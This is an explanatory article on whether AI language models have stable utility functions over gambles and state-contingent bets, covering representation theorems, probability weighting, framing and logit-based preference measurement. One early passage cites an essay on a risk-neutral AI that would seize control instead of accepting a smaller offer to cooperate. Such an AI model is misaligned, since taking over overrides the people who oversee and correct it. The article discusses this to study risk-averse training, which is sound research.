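# Do AI agents have stable utility functions over risky and state-contingent payoffs?

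## What it would mean for an AI agent to have a stable utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each option open to an agent, so that the agent always picks the option with the highest number. Economists and philosophers developed the idea mainly to describe how people choose when results are uncertain. Researchers now apply it to AI systems, above all to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point to models that already negotiate for people, inform lending decisions and advise households on saving. If one utility function fits a model's choices even when the question changes, anyone who knows the function can predict what the model will do with a new gamble, which is much harder if each question needs a different function.

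### A sure thing and a gamble

Suppose an agent must choose between 10 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, with nothing if it loses. (Here a token is a unit of payment; the units of text that language models produce are called "text tokens".) The agent's *preference relation* records which of two options it prefers, or whether it is indifferent. The relation is *complete* if it covers every pair of options. It is *transitive* if, whenever the agent likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it also likes A at least as much as C. A *utility index* assigns numbers to the options that match the agent's ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the theorem that, for a finite set of options, a utility index exists exactly when the relation is complete and transitive. Under these two conditions, the options can be ranked from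 worst to best, with ties allowed, and numbered in that order.

Both options in the example are *lotteries*, lists of outcomes with stated probabilities that sum to one. The sure 10 is a lottery with one outcome at probability 1. A *state-contingent payoff*, or *act*, instead attaches outcomes to states of the world, and the agent isn't told the odds. For example, it might pay 20 tokens if a certain website is down at noon and nothing if it is up. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility, compares the two cases. The difference matters for testing because an agent that takes a sure 10 over the website bet may have little use for the extra tokens, or it may think the site is reliable, and one choice doesn't show which. The agent can also be offered a choice between 20 tokens if the site is down and 20 if it is up. Its choice shows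 which state it treats as more likely, as long as it prefers 20 tokens to none.

### Expected value and expected utility

The *expected value* of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its payoffs. For the gamble this is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens, the same as the sure thing, so an agent that went by expected value alone would be indifferent. *Expected utility* averages the utilities of the outcomes instead:

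EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where each x is an outcome, p its probability and u(x) its utility. Let the utility of a number of tokens be its square root. Then the sure 10 has a utility of about 3.16 and the gamble an expected utility of about 2.24, and the agent takes the sure 10. The gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that this agent finds exactly as good, is 5 tokens, since the square root of 5 is also about 2.24. An agent of this kind is risk-averse: each further token adds less utility than the one before. A risk-neutral agent has a straight line for its utility function, and for that agent expected utility and expected value give the same ranking.

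How much an AI's utility function curves can have large consequences. *Risk-Averse AIs*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, describes a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of seizing control of everything. Rebellion is worth as much to this AI as owning half the universe, so it would not accept a smaller offer to cooperate. Forethought therefore suggests that companies try to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that a smaller guaranteed offer would be enough.

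Calculations like these require numbers that represent more than the order of the outcomes. An *ordinal* index represents only the order, so averaging its values is meaningless. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory shows this with two pairs of prizes at even odds. The first pair has utilities 2 and 4, which average 3, and the second has 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Replacing the 5 with 10 leaves the order of the prizes unchanged but raises the second pair's average to 5, which is higher than the first pair's.

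A *cardinal* index also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. The usual way to measure it is with lotteries, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If nothing has a utility of 0 and 20 tokens have a utility of 1, then the utility of 10 tokens is the chance of winning at which the agent is indifferent between a sure 10 tokens and a lottery that pays 20 or nothing. For the square-root agent that chance is about 71%, so 10 tokens have a utility of about 0.71. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. A scale from 1 to 5 would put 10 tokens at about 3.8 and describe the same agent.

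### Three claims that people run together

The claim that an AI agent "has a utility function" may mean only that some utility index fits its choices. It may also mean that the index has the *expected-utility form*, where the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Or it may mean that the index is *stable*, so that it stays the same when someone repeats or rewords the question or gives the agent a different task. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

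An agent might treat a stated chance of one half as if it were 0.4, and a stated chance of one quarter as if it were 0.3. It might then multiply each payoff by its adjusted chance and pick the option with the larger result.

| Option | Stated chance | Chance as the agent treats it | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens for certain | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Half chance of 20 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Quarter chance of 20 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 6 |
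| Half chance of 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 |

No expected-utility function fits this ranking, even though it is complete and has no cycles, and the last column is a utility index for it. If the utility of nothing is 0, an expected-utility agent that prefers a sure 10 to a half chance of 20 must have u(10) > 0.5 × u(20). Halving both sides gives 0.5 × u(10) > 0.25 × u(20), so it must also prefer a half chance of 10 to a quarter chance of 20. This agent prefers the quarter chance of 20. That violates the *independence axiom*, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves the preference between them unchanged. Here, each lottery is mixed in equal parts with a lottery that pays nothing. The cause is *probability weighting*, which means treating a stated probability as larger or smaller than it is. It is a main ingredient of prospect theory, the best-known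 psychological account of risky choice.

The same choice can be described in terms of giving tokens back. The agent receives 20 tokens and must either give back 10 for certain or toss a coin, giving back all 20 on tails and nothing on heads. As before, it ends with either 10 tokens for certain or a half chance of 20. If it takes the coin toss this time, after taking the sure 10 earlier, it shows a *framing effect*. Probability weighting still leaves one ranking of lotteries, from which someone who knew the agent's weights could predict its choices. This reversal rules out any single ranking, because the sure 10 would have to rank both above and below the same gamble.

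Maximising expected utility does not guarantee a stable utility function either. An agent could follow the square-root rule whenever a question mentions gains and plain expected value whenever it mentions losses. It would maximise expected utility perfectly in each setting, but with a different utility function.

Published results can look stronger than they are when different claims about utility are confused. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports utilities fitted to the pairwise choices of seven language models. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, which is good evidence that a utility index fits the models' choices. But the options were religions, animals, countries and policies, with no probabilities attached, so the result is not evidence for or against the expected-utility form. It also doesn't establish that the ranking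 carries over to other behaviour, and the paper's subtitle refers to "a utility-behavior gap".

### Repeats, wordings and tasks

Stability across *repeats* means that an agent gives the same answer each time it is asked exactly the same question. A language model can pass this test without having a settled ranking, because its operator can set it to always return its most probable answer.

Stability across *wordings* is harder to achieve, and it comes in several kinds. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which concerns choices between short-term and long-term rewards, tests three of them separately in 30 models by swapping the order of the options, changing their labels from a/b to x/y, and changing the surrounding scenario. For most models, changing the labels had almost no effect at some time horizons and more effect at others. Changing the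 scenario shifted some models' answers by more than 20 percentage points and barely shifted others'. A new scenario can change what is at stake, so a model that takes fewer risks with a pension than with a prize draw may be responding to a real difference. This counts as instability across wordings only if the two descriptions are equivalent.

Stability across *tasks* means that the utility function inferred from one kind of task predicts what the agent does in another. For instance, a model that picks a sure 10 over a gamble in a questionnaire would also avoid gambles when managing a budget.

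### Reading a choice from a language model

The agent in most of this research is a language model that receives a written question and must choose an option. It is debatable whether such a model counts as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) object that a bare language model's answers to questionnaires are a poor guide to the behaviour of AI agents that can carry out the actions described. This objection mainly concerns stability across tasks. Researchers can still use a questionnaire to test whether a model's answers to it are coherent, which is not guaranteed.

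A language model gives probabilities before it gives an answer. At each step it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every text token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. If the possible answers are the labels A and B, the odds of A against B are

P(A) / P(B) = exp((logit of A − logit of B) / τ)

where τ, the *temperature*, is a setting that controls how random the draw is. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the model answers A about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero it always answers A, and only the order of the options remains visible.

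Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is equivalent to a *random utility model*, in which each option has a fixed utility plus random noise and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. The logits serve as the utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. The equivalence is exact, but we learn little from it because it holds for any model that produces text this way, including one that answers nonsensically. The logits within a single question can always be ranked, so the test, as Buchanan and Foster acknowledge, is whether rankings from separate questions are consistent with one another.

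In one study, researchers collected data by describing two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation and asking the model for "A or B only". Each question ended with the words "I choose Option", so the next token was the model's choice. For seven models with public weights, they read the logits directly. For five commercial models, whose workings are hidden, they mostly asked the same question many times and counted the answers. Even with this simple format, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B.

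Position is a bigger problem. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, put nearly all their probability on one label. Asking every question twice with the options swapped, and taking half the difference between the two logit gaps, removes this bias. Suppose a model favours a sure 10 tokens over the gamble by 1 unit but adds a bonus of 3 to whichever option comes first. The gap in favour of A is 4 when the sure 10 is first and 2 when the gamble is first. Half the difference is 1, which is the model's preference without the bonus. The most likely answer is A both times, so it doesn't reveal that preference. The bonus decides the answer only when the options are close in value. A choice between 10 tokens and a half chance of 20 is therefore an unreliable test for a risk-neutral model, which values the two equally.

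Other designs average over differences in labels, wording and order. The algorithm in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) labels each pair of items with random letters, presents the pair in several phrasings and in both orders, repeats each version a set number of times, discards answers it cannot parse and adds up the wins. This pooling reduces bias but can hide instability. If a model always chooses the sure 10 in one phrasing and always chooses the gamble in another, the pooled count shows an even split, which looks the same as indifference.

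Researchers must also decide whether to let the model decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how models rank values, uses one version of the test that forces a choice and another that also allows "Equal Preference" or "Depends". A forced choice produces a complete preference relation for any model, because the format allows no other result.

Buchanan and Foster studied models that answer at once, and they compare the result to fast, intuitive human judgment. Many current models write out their reasoning first, which largely settles the answer before the model outputs a label. The logits at that point reflect the outcome of one line of reasoning, so a fair estimate needs many separate runs. Reasoning may also change which utility function fits. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found the leading models of 2026 more stable, more consistent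 and closer to risk-neutral than older ones, and it attributes the stability and consistency to a greater tendency to maximise expected value. A model that multiplies 0.5 by 20 gets 10 however the question is phrased, so its choices fit a stable utility function because it repeats the same calculation.

### What a fitted utility describes

Decision theorists have long disagreed over whether utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, or only a convenient summary of preferences. Many of the founders held the second view. In *Expected utility*, Quiggin (2002) recalls that Leonard Savage, who built the theory of choice among acts, warned against confusing utilities derived from gambles with the older notion of utility in riskless situations. Quiggin also recalls that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". On this view, the square-root curve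 summarises which gambles an agent accepts but does not measure how much the agent enjoys its tenth token.

This caution suits language models because their choices are most of the evidence researchers have. A utility function fitted to those choices does not by itself show that the model wants anything or has experiences. Buchanan and Foster estimate that one extra unit on their utility scale moves the logit by about 1.5 in Gemma 4 31B and by 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B, so Gemma's answers are far less random at the same temperature. These estimates do not show whether anything matters more to Gemma than to Llama, because utility scales have no common unit across agents, whether they are people or programs.

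## From consistent preferences to expected utility: the representation theorems

A representation theorem lists conditions on an agent's preferences and proves that any agent who meets them chooses as if it were maximising a utility function of a particular form. The weakest conditions yield an ordinal utility function, which only ranks the options. Stronger conditions yield the expected-utility form, and further conditions also yield probabilities for bets without stated odds. These conditions all concern preferences between options, so an observer can look for violations without knowing how the agent works internally.

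### Finitely many options

For a finite set of options, a simple counting argument shows that completeness and transitivity are enough to represent an agent's preferences with numerical scores. Each option's score is the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as every option counted in B's score, so A's score can't be lower than B's. If the agent strictly prefers A to B, A's score is higher, because it counts A and B's score does not. By completeness, the agent either strictly prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them, so the scores reproduce the whole ranking.

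The agent from the earlier example treats a half chance as 0.4 and a quarter chance as 0.3. We can score its options 4 for a sure 10 tokens, 3 for a half chance of 20, 2 for a quarter chance of 20 and 1 for a half chance of 10. These scores rank the options in the same order as the earlier index values of 10, 8, 6 and 4.

Both conditions are also necessary. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its utility index would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Counting still gives every option a score of 2, one point for itself and one for the option it beats. These equal scores suggest indifference, but the agent prefers one option to the other in every pair. Adding up a language model's wins will produce a score for every option whatever the model answers, so the existence of scores is no evidence that the model has a ranking.

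Incomplete preferences can't be represented by a single utility function, for a different reason. An agent that cares about both speed and accuracy might have no view on how much accuracy a given gain in speed is worth. Assigning one number to each option can't express this, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Economists can describe such an agent with a set of utility functions. The agent counts one option as at least as good as another only when every function in the set gives it at least as high a value.

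### Infinitely many options

Even with two prizes there are infinitely many lotteries, one for each probability between 0 and 1. If the options can be put in an endless list, we can still number them one at a time to reflect preferences. Each new option gets a number above, below or between those already used, and there is always room because another fraction lies between any two fractions. This method fails when there are too many options to fit even in an endless list, as with the points on a line.

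Suppose an agent ranks plans lexicographically, first by safety and then by payment when two plans are equally safe. If safety and payment can each be any real number, this ranking is complete and transitive but has no utility index.

To see why, suppose it had one. At each safety level, a plan that pays 2 has a higher utility than a plan that pays 1, so there is a gap between their utilities. Gaps for different safety levels can't overlap, since any plan at the higher level beats both plans at the lower level. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each safety level would have a fraction of its own. But there are as many safety levels as real numbers, and more real numbers than fractions, which is a contradiction.

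Gérard Debreu's theorem of 1954 rules out such cases by adding a condition called *continuity*. If every option in a sequence is at least as good as Y, and the sequence converges on X, then X must be at least as good as Y, and the same must hold with "at most as good". The agent above violates this. Plans with safety 5.1, 5.01, 5.001 and so on that pay nothing all beat a plan with safety 5 that pays 1. They converge on a plan with safety 5 that pays nothing, which loses to it. Debreu showed that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over bundles of finitely many goods always have a utility index, and that the index can itself be continuous. (His proof had a gap, which he later repaired.)

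No experiment can test continuity directly, because an experiment can include only finitely many questions. If safety levels are whole numbers and payments are whole numbers from 0 to 99, the index 100 × safety + payment ranks every option as the lexicographic agent does. An agent that would give up safety for a large enough payment, but was never offered one, would make the same choices. So when a model always puts safety first in a questionnaire, we can't conclude that it would do so however large the payment.

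### The von Neumann-Morgenstern construction

An index for lotteries need not have the expected-utility form, as the agent that weights probabilities showed. In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that four conditions on preferences over lotteries are enough to guarantee it. The first two are completeness and transitivity, which must now hold for all lotteries. The other two, for any lotteries L, M and N, are:

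- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between M and a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a mixture of L and N is at least as good as the same mixture of M and N, whatever N is and whatever the proportions, so long as L and M keep some weight.

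Continuity for lotteries also rules out absolute priorities. An agent might prefer 20 tokens to 10, and 10 tokens to losing all its data, but refuse any risk of losing the data, however small, to get 20 tokens instead of 10. No probability of losing the data would make this agent indifferent between the gamble and a sure 10 tokens, so it has no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function. The axiom can seem wrong for outcomes this bad, but people do accept a small risk of death for a minor gain, such as when they cross a busy road to buy a newspaper.

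The proof builds the utility function step by step. Suppose the possible outcomes are nothing, 5 tokens, 10 tokens and 20 tokens, with 20 the best for the agent and nothing the worst. Set u(nothing) = 0 and u(20) = 1. Lotteries between these two outcomes provide a scale for measuring utility. Call a lottery that pays 20 tokens with a 70% chance and otherwise nothing a "70% ticket", and likewise for other percentages.

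Tickets can be used for measurement only if the agent prefers those with better odds, and the proof first uses independence to show that it does. The agent prefers 20 tokens to nothing. By independence, it still prefers the tokens when each option is mixed with nothing in the proportion 70 to 30, so it prefers a 70% ticket to nothing. A 50% ticket is the same as a 5/7 chance of a 70% ticket and a 2/7 chance of nothing, since 5/7 of 70% is 50%. A 70% ticket is the same as a 5/7 chance of a 70% ticket and a 2/7 chance of another 70% ticket. These two mixtures differ only in the 2/7 part, where one has nothing and the other has a 70% ticket, so by independence the agent prefers the 70% ticket to the 50% ticket.

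By continuity, the agent is indifferent between 10 tokens and some ticket. There is only one such ticket, because the agent strictly prefers better odds. If it is the 70% ticket, then u(10) = 0.7. Likewise, if the agent is indifferent between 5 tokens and the 50% ticket, then u(5) = 0.5.

We can now value any other lottery. Take an even chance of 10 tokens or 5 tokens. By independence, replacing the 10 tokens with a 70% ticket leaves the agent indifferent, because the two are equally good and the rest of the lottery is unchanged. Replacing the 5 tokens with a 50% ticket also leaves it indifferent. The agent now faces an even chance of a 70% ticket or a 50% ticket, and its overall chance of winning 20 tokens is

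0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6

The original lottery is therefore exactly as good as a 60% ticket, and 60% is also its expected utility. The same substitution turns every lottery into a ticket whose odds equal the lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers better odds, it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which completes the proof. In this example, the agent would choose a sure 10, which is worth a 70% ticket, over the even chance of 10 or 5, but would choose the even chance over a sure 5.

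The choice of 0 and 1 for the two extreme outcomes was arbitrary, but once they are fixed nothing else is. Let v be any other utility function with the expected-utility form that fits the same preferences. Since the agent is indifferent between 10 tokens and a 70% ticket, v must satisfy

v(10) = 0.7 × v(20) + 0.3 × v(nothing)

If v(nothing) is 100 and v(20) is 300, then v(10) must be 240. In general, v equals a + b × u, where b is positive. Economists call this uniqueness up to scale and zero point. It holds only among functions with the expected-utility form. Squaring the expected utility of every lottery leaves the order of the lotteries unchanged, so the squares are also a utility index, but they are not probability-weighted averages of any values assigned to the outcomes.

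The mathematics is beyond serious doubt. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote the existence and uniqueness proofs in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Disputes about the theorem concern its axioms, mostly the independence axiom.

If independence fails, measuring utility with tickets still gives numbers, but they depend on the method. We can see this with the earlier agent, which treats a half chance as 0.4 and a quarter chance as 0.3, if we assume that it never treats better odds as worse. To match a sure 10 tokens, it needs a ticket whose odds it treats as 0.5. It treats a 50% ticket as only 0.4, so the matching ticket must have odds above 50%, which puts u(10) above 0.5. We could instead find the ticket that matches a half chance of 10. The agent values that lottery at 4 and a 25% ticket at 6, so the matching ticket has odds below 25%. Under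 expected utility, u(10) would be twice those odds, or less than 0.5. Each measurement looks reasonable alone, but they contradict each other. People show a similar inconsistency in the choices devised by Maurice Allais. A good test of the expected-utility form therefore needs more than one kind of lottery.

### Utility from how often an agent chooses

All of this assumes that the agent gives one answer to each question, but a language model may answer differently on each run. Debreu proved another theorem that suits this case, which uses how often the agent picks one option over another. Its main condition is that, for any four options A, B, C and D, the agent picks A over B at least as often as it picks C over D exactly when it picks A over C at least as often as it picks B over D.

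If a larger gap in utility makes a choice more frequent, the condition follows from simple algebra, because u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D) is the same inequality as u(A) − u(C) ≥ u(B) − u(D). Debreu proved the converse, that if the condition holds and the set of options is rich enough to produce every intermediate frequency, then some utility function has gaps in the same order as the frequencies. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time, C over D 60%, A over C 55% and B over D 65%. Then no such utility function exists, even though the model always picks the earlier letter more often than the later one, so its majority choices contain no cycle.

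This gives a cardinal utility without offering the agent any gambles, but it need not match the utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives. A model might pick 10 tokens over nothing exactly as often as it picks 20 over 10, which puts 10 tokens halfway up the frequency scale. The same model might be indifferent between 10 tokens and a 70% chance of 20 tokens, which puts 10 tokens at 0.7 on the lottery scale. These results are consistent because the frequency scale measures how reliably the model tells options apart, while the lottery scale measures the risks it will take. Utilities from the frequency scale therefore shouldn't be averaged to predict choices between gambles unless someone has checked that the two scales agree.

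### Savage: probabilities from bets

An agent choosing between lotteries knows the odds, but with state-contingent payoffs it has to judge them itself. Savage showed in 1954 that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy certain axioms, they can reveal both its probabilities and its utilities. The most important axiom is the *sure-thing principle*, which has the same role here as independence has for lotteries. Suppose a website may be fast, slow or down at noon, and an agent compares bets on its status that pay in tokens.

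| Act | Fast | Slow | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A and B pay the same if the site is down, so the "down" state gives no reason to choose between them. The same is true of C and D. If the site is not down, C pays what A pays and D pays what B pays. Under the sure-thing principle, an agent that prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D. An expected-utility agent always obeys this principle, because the term for "down" is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels.

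Probabilities come from the kind of bet described earlier, in which the agent chooses which of two events will win it the same prize. Its choice shows which event it thinks more probable only if it would choose the same event for any prize worth having, which one of Savage's axioms requires.

Bets like these only put events in order of probability. To get numbers, Savage assumed that the agent can divide the possible states into arbitrarily many small events, for instance by adding the results of a long series of coin tosses to the description of the world. Suppose the agent regards 100 such events as equally likely. If it would rather bet on the site being down than on any 30 of them, but would rather bet on any 31 of them than on the site, then its probability for "down" is between 0.30 and 0.31. Finer and finer divisions narrow the range to a single number. Once every event has a probability,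 each act becomes a lottery, and utilities follow much as they did for von Neumann and Morgenstern.

The remaining axioms require that preferences over acts are complete and transitive, that the agent isn't indifferent among all acts, and that it ranks sure outcomes the same way within every event it cares about. For example, an agent that prefers 20 tokens to 10 must still prefer 20 to 10 if the site is down. Together, the axioms yield a single probability for each event and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point.

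### Anscombe and Aumann: adding a roulette wheel

Savage's proof is long, and it needs infinitely many states. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter proof by combining acts with lotteries. *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025), lecture notes from a University of Pittsburgh economics course, explains the idea with a horse race followed by a spin of a roulette wheel. People can disagree about which horse will win, but everyone knows the odds on the wheel. An Anscombe-Aumann act assigns a lottery to each horse, so the winning horse determines which lottery the agent plays.

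The wheel makes it easy to measure a belief. Suppose an agent is indifferent between receiving 20 tokens if the site is down and a ticket that has a 30% chance of paying 20 tokens whether the site is up or down. The agent's probability that the site is down is then 0.3. The wheel supplies events with known odds, so we don't need to split the world into a hundred equally likely events.

The proof has two stages. In the first, the agent's preferences over acts satisfy the same four axioms as before, except that mixing now works state by state: an equal mixture of two acts gives, for each horse, an equal mixture of their lotteries. These axioms yield a value for each act of the form

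V = V₁(lottery if horse 1 wins) + V₂(lottery if horse 2 wins) + …

where each V is an expected utility with its own utility function. The lecture notes stress that there is no unique set of probabilities at this stage. A lottery might count heavily in the sum because the agent thinks the horse likely to win, or because it cares more about prizes when that horse wins.

In the second stage the agent must also satisfy *state-independence*, which means that it ranks lotteries in the same way whichever horse wins. (The condition leaves out horses whose prizes never affect its choices.) By the uniqueness result for lotteries, functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in scale and zero point. The separate utility functions are therefore stretched or shifted copies of a single function u. If the copy for horse 1 is stretched by a factor of 3 and the copy for horse 2 by a factor of 1,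 the theorem converts these factors into probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. The value of an act becomes

V = P(horse 1) × EU(lottery if horse 1 wins) + P(horse 2) × EU(lottery if horse 2 wins) + …

where EU is the expected utility of a lottery, now calculated with the same u for every horse.

### Beliefs and stakes look the same

Treating all of the weight an agent gives to payoffs in a state as probability is a convention, and the agent's choices can't justify it. Suppose two agents bet tokens on whether a website is down, and the utility of a payment is proportional to its size. One agent thinks the site is equally likely to be down or up, but values tokens twice as much if it is down. The other thinks the site has a 2/3 chance of being down, and values tokens the same either way. Both agents give payments twice as much weight if the site is down, so they choose the same bets despite their different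 beliefs.

| Tokens if down | Tokens if up | Equal odds, double worth if down | Odds of 2/3 and 1/3, equal worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 6.7 |

Each number in the last column is two thirds of the number beside it. The same ratio holds for every possible bet, so the two agents rank all bets identically, and nobody can tell them apart by their choices between bets.

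The trick works for any probabilities. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, starts from an agent with probability p(s) for each state s and replaces it with any other probability q(s), as long as neither is zero. Multiplying the utility of every outcome in state s by p(s)/q(s) cancels the change:

p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x)

The sum over all states is unchanged, so every act has the same expected utility as before. Even a complete record of the agent's preferences over acts would therefore fit both descriptions.

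Savage's axioms do not exclude this possibility, even though they require the agent to rank outcomes in the same way in every event. That requirement rules out some kinds of dependence on the state, such as wanting an umbrella when it rains but preferring not to carry one when it's dry. But doubling the worth of tokens when the site is down does not change how the agent ranks amounts of them, because 20 tokens are still better than 10. Nor does it make the comparison between two bets depend on the size of the prize. Baccelli points out that the rescaled description must satisfy every axiom that the original does, since both describe the same preferences.

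Baccelli gives an example, which he traces to Schervish and co-authors, in which a dollar and a euro have equal value if an event happens, but a euro is worth two dollars if it doesn't. When the prize is in dollars, the agent is indifferent between betting on the event and betting against it. An observer who assumes that the value of a dollar is fixed will infer that the agent gives the event a probability of one half. When the prize is in euros, the agent prefers to bet against the event, because euros are worth more if it doesn't happen. An observer who assumes that the value of a euro is fixed will infer a probability of one third. An observer cannot tell from the bets alone which currency to treat as fixed.

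So when a theorem gives a unique probability, that probability is unique only among representations in which utility does not depend on the state. An AI agent's bets on whether a website will go down may therefore not reveal how likely it thinks that is. If the agent runs on the site's servers and can't spend tokens while they are off, it might put little value on a bet that pays tokens if the site goes down, even if it is almost certain that the site will.

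### Ways to separate belief from value

One remedy is to ask about more than acts. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds a second preference relation, over lotteries whose outcomes are pairs of a state and a prize. For example, an agent could compare two imaginary situations in which the site has a stated 50% chance of being down. In one, the agent gets 20 tokens only if the site is down, and in the other, it gets 20 tokens only if the site is up. Because the odds are stated and equal, the agent's preference shows in which state it values tokens more. The paper requires both preference relations to satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and to agree within each state. It proves that these conditions hold exactly when the agent ranks acts by expected utility, with a subjective probability and utilities that may vary by state.

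These comparisons are hypothetical, since the agent can't choose the odds that the site is down. Economists who accept only actual choices as evidence therefore reject both these comparisons and direct questions about the agent's beliefs. The objection has less force for language models, because most experiments on them use hypothetical questions anyway. A researcher can also ask a model how likely an event is, though its answer may not match the probability that best explains its bets.

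Economists who insist on actual choices have usually held that beliefs are measurable only if the agent can influence the state, for instance by working to keep the site up. Baccelli argues that this isn't necessary, and that some agents who violate expected utility reveal their beliefs without any such influence. Suppose an agent thinks only that the chance of the site being down is somewhere between 40% and 60%, and values each bet by the lowest expected utility in that range. It will use 40% for bets that pay more if the site is down, and 60% for bets that pay more if it is up. To describe this agent with different probabilities, an observer has to multiply the probabilities of "down" by some factor a and those of "up" by some factor b, and adjust utilities to compensate. The new probabilities must add up to one for both kinds of bet:

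0.4a + 0.6b = 1 and 0.6a + 0.4b = 1

Only a = b = 1 satisfies both equations, so only the original description fits. An expected-utility agent uses the same probabilities for every bet, which gives just one equation with infinitely many solutions. Baccelli's general result requires as many linearly independent probability distributions over the states as there are states. It also assumes that the value of an outcome in a given state does not depend on which act led to it. He does not present the result as a defense of the view that choices reveal beliefs, partly because a range of probabilities inferred from cautious choices may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as much as a belief.

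Most experiments on risk in language models give the odds in the question, which makes the problem less acute. It becomes more acute if a model acts on odds other than those stated, or treats a bet on a real event as information about its situation.

### What the theorems leave open

In every theorem here, an agent satisfies the axioms if and only if it behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Whether a given person or program satisfies them is an empirical question. An agent that satisfies them need not calculate utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as whatever makes it legitimate to take expectations.

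Whether a rational agent ought to satisfy the axioms is also a separate question. Savage thought so, and many of his followers have held that evidence of people violating the axioms is irrelevant because the axioms describe how people should choose. Shafer (1986) concluded in *Savage Revisited* that they can't set this evidence aside, because Savage's argument relies heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted. Others defend the axioms with money pumps, in which an agent that violates the axioms accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

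The axioms cover every possible lottery or act, but an experiment tests only a few, so it can refute the axioms with one clear violation but can't prove that they hold everywhere. Researchers therefore ask whether at least one utility function fits the observed choices. Again let u(nothing) = 0 and u(20) = 1. An agent that takes 10 tokens over a ticket with a 50% chance of 20 must have u(10) > 0.5, and one that takes an 80% ticket over 10 tokens must have u(10) < 0.8. Any value in between fits both choices, so the data support the expected-utility form without determining how much the agent dislikes risk. Another choice might narrow the range or leave it empty, in which case no utility function fits. Afriat's theorem provides a similar test for purchases made from a limited budget.

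The theorems also concern a single preference relation, so none of them implies that an agent's preferences will stay the same when someone repeats the question or gives it a different task.

The theorems do, however, assume that preferences are stable across wordings, because they define preferences over lotteries and acts, not over descriptions of them. The agent that reversed its choice when it had to give tokens back therefore has no single preference relation over lotteries for the axioms to apply to.

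One could restore consistency by treating the two descriptions of the sure 10 tokens as different options, or by counting "10 tokens after giving 10 back" as a different outcome from "10 tokens". But a utility function over descriptions makes no prediction about a new description, and if outcomes are divided finely enough, almost any behaviour maximises some expected utility. Researchers therefore have to decide which descriptions are equivalent before they test an agent.

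Constructing a utility function depends on one such decision, which is to treat an even chance of a 70% ticket or a 50% ticket as the same option as a 60% ticket, because the overall chance of winning is 60% either way. A language model receives these as two different texts, and it may not do the arithmetic that shows they are equal.

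## How probability weighting and framing depart from expected utility

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published what became the best-known counterexample to expected utility. It consists of two easy choices, and most people's answers fit no utility function. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave a simpler version to 95 people. The prizes were hypothetical and in Israeli pounds, and a typical family then took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

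| Question | Smaller prize | Chose it | Larger prize | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High odds | 3,000 for certain | 80% | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
| Low odds | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |

Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. An expected-utility maximiser who takes the sure 3,000 must have

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

One who takes the 20% chance of 4,000 must have 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000). Multiplying both sides by 4 gives

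0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000)

No utility function satisfies both inequalities, whatever its curvature. Each low-odds gamble gives a 25% chance of the corresponding high-odds option and a 75% chance of nothing, so the common pattern of choices violates the independence axiom.

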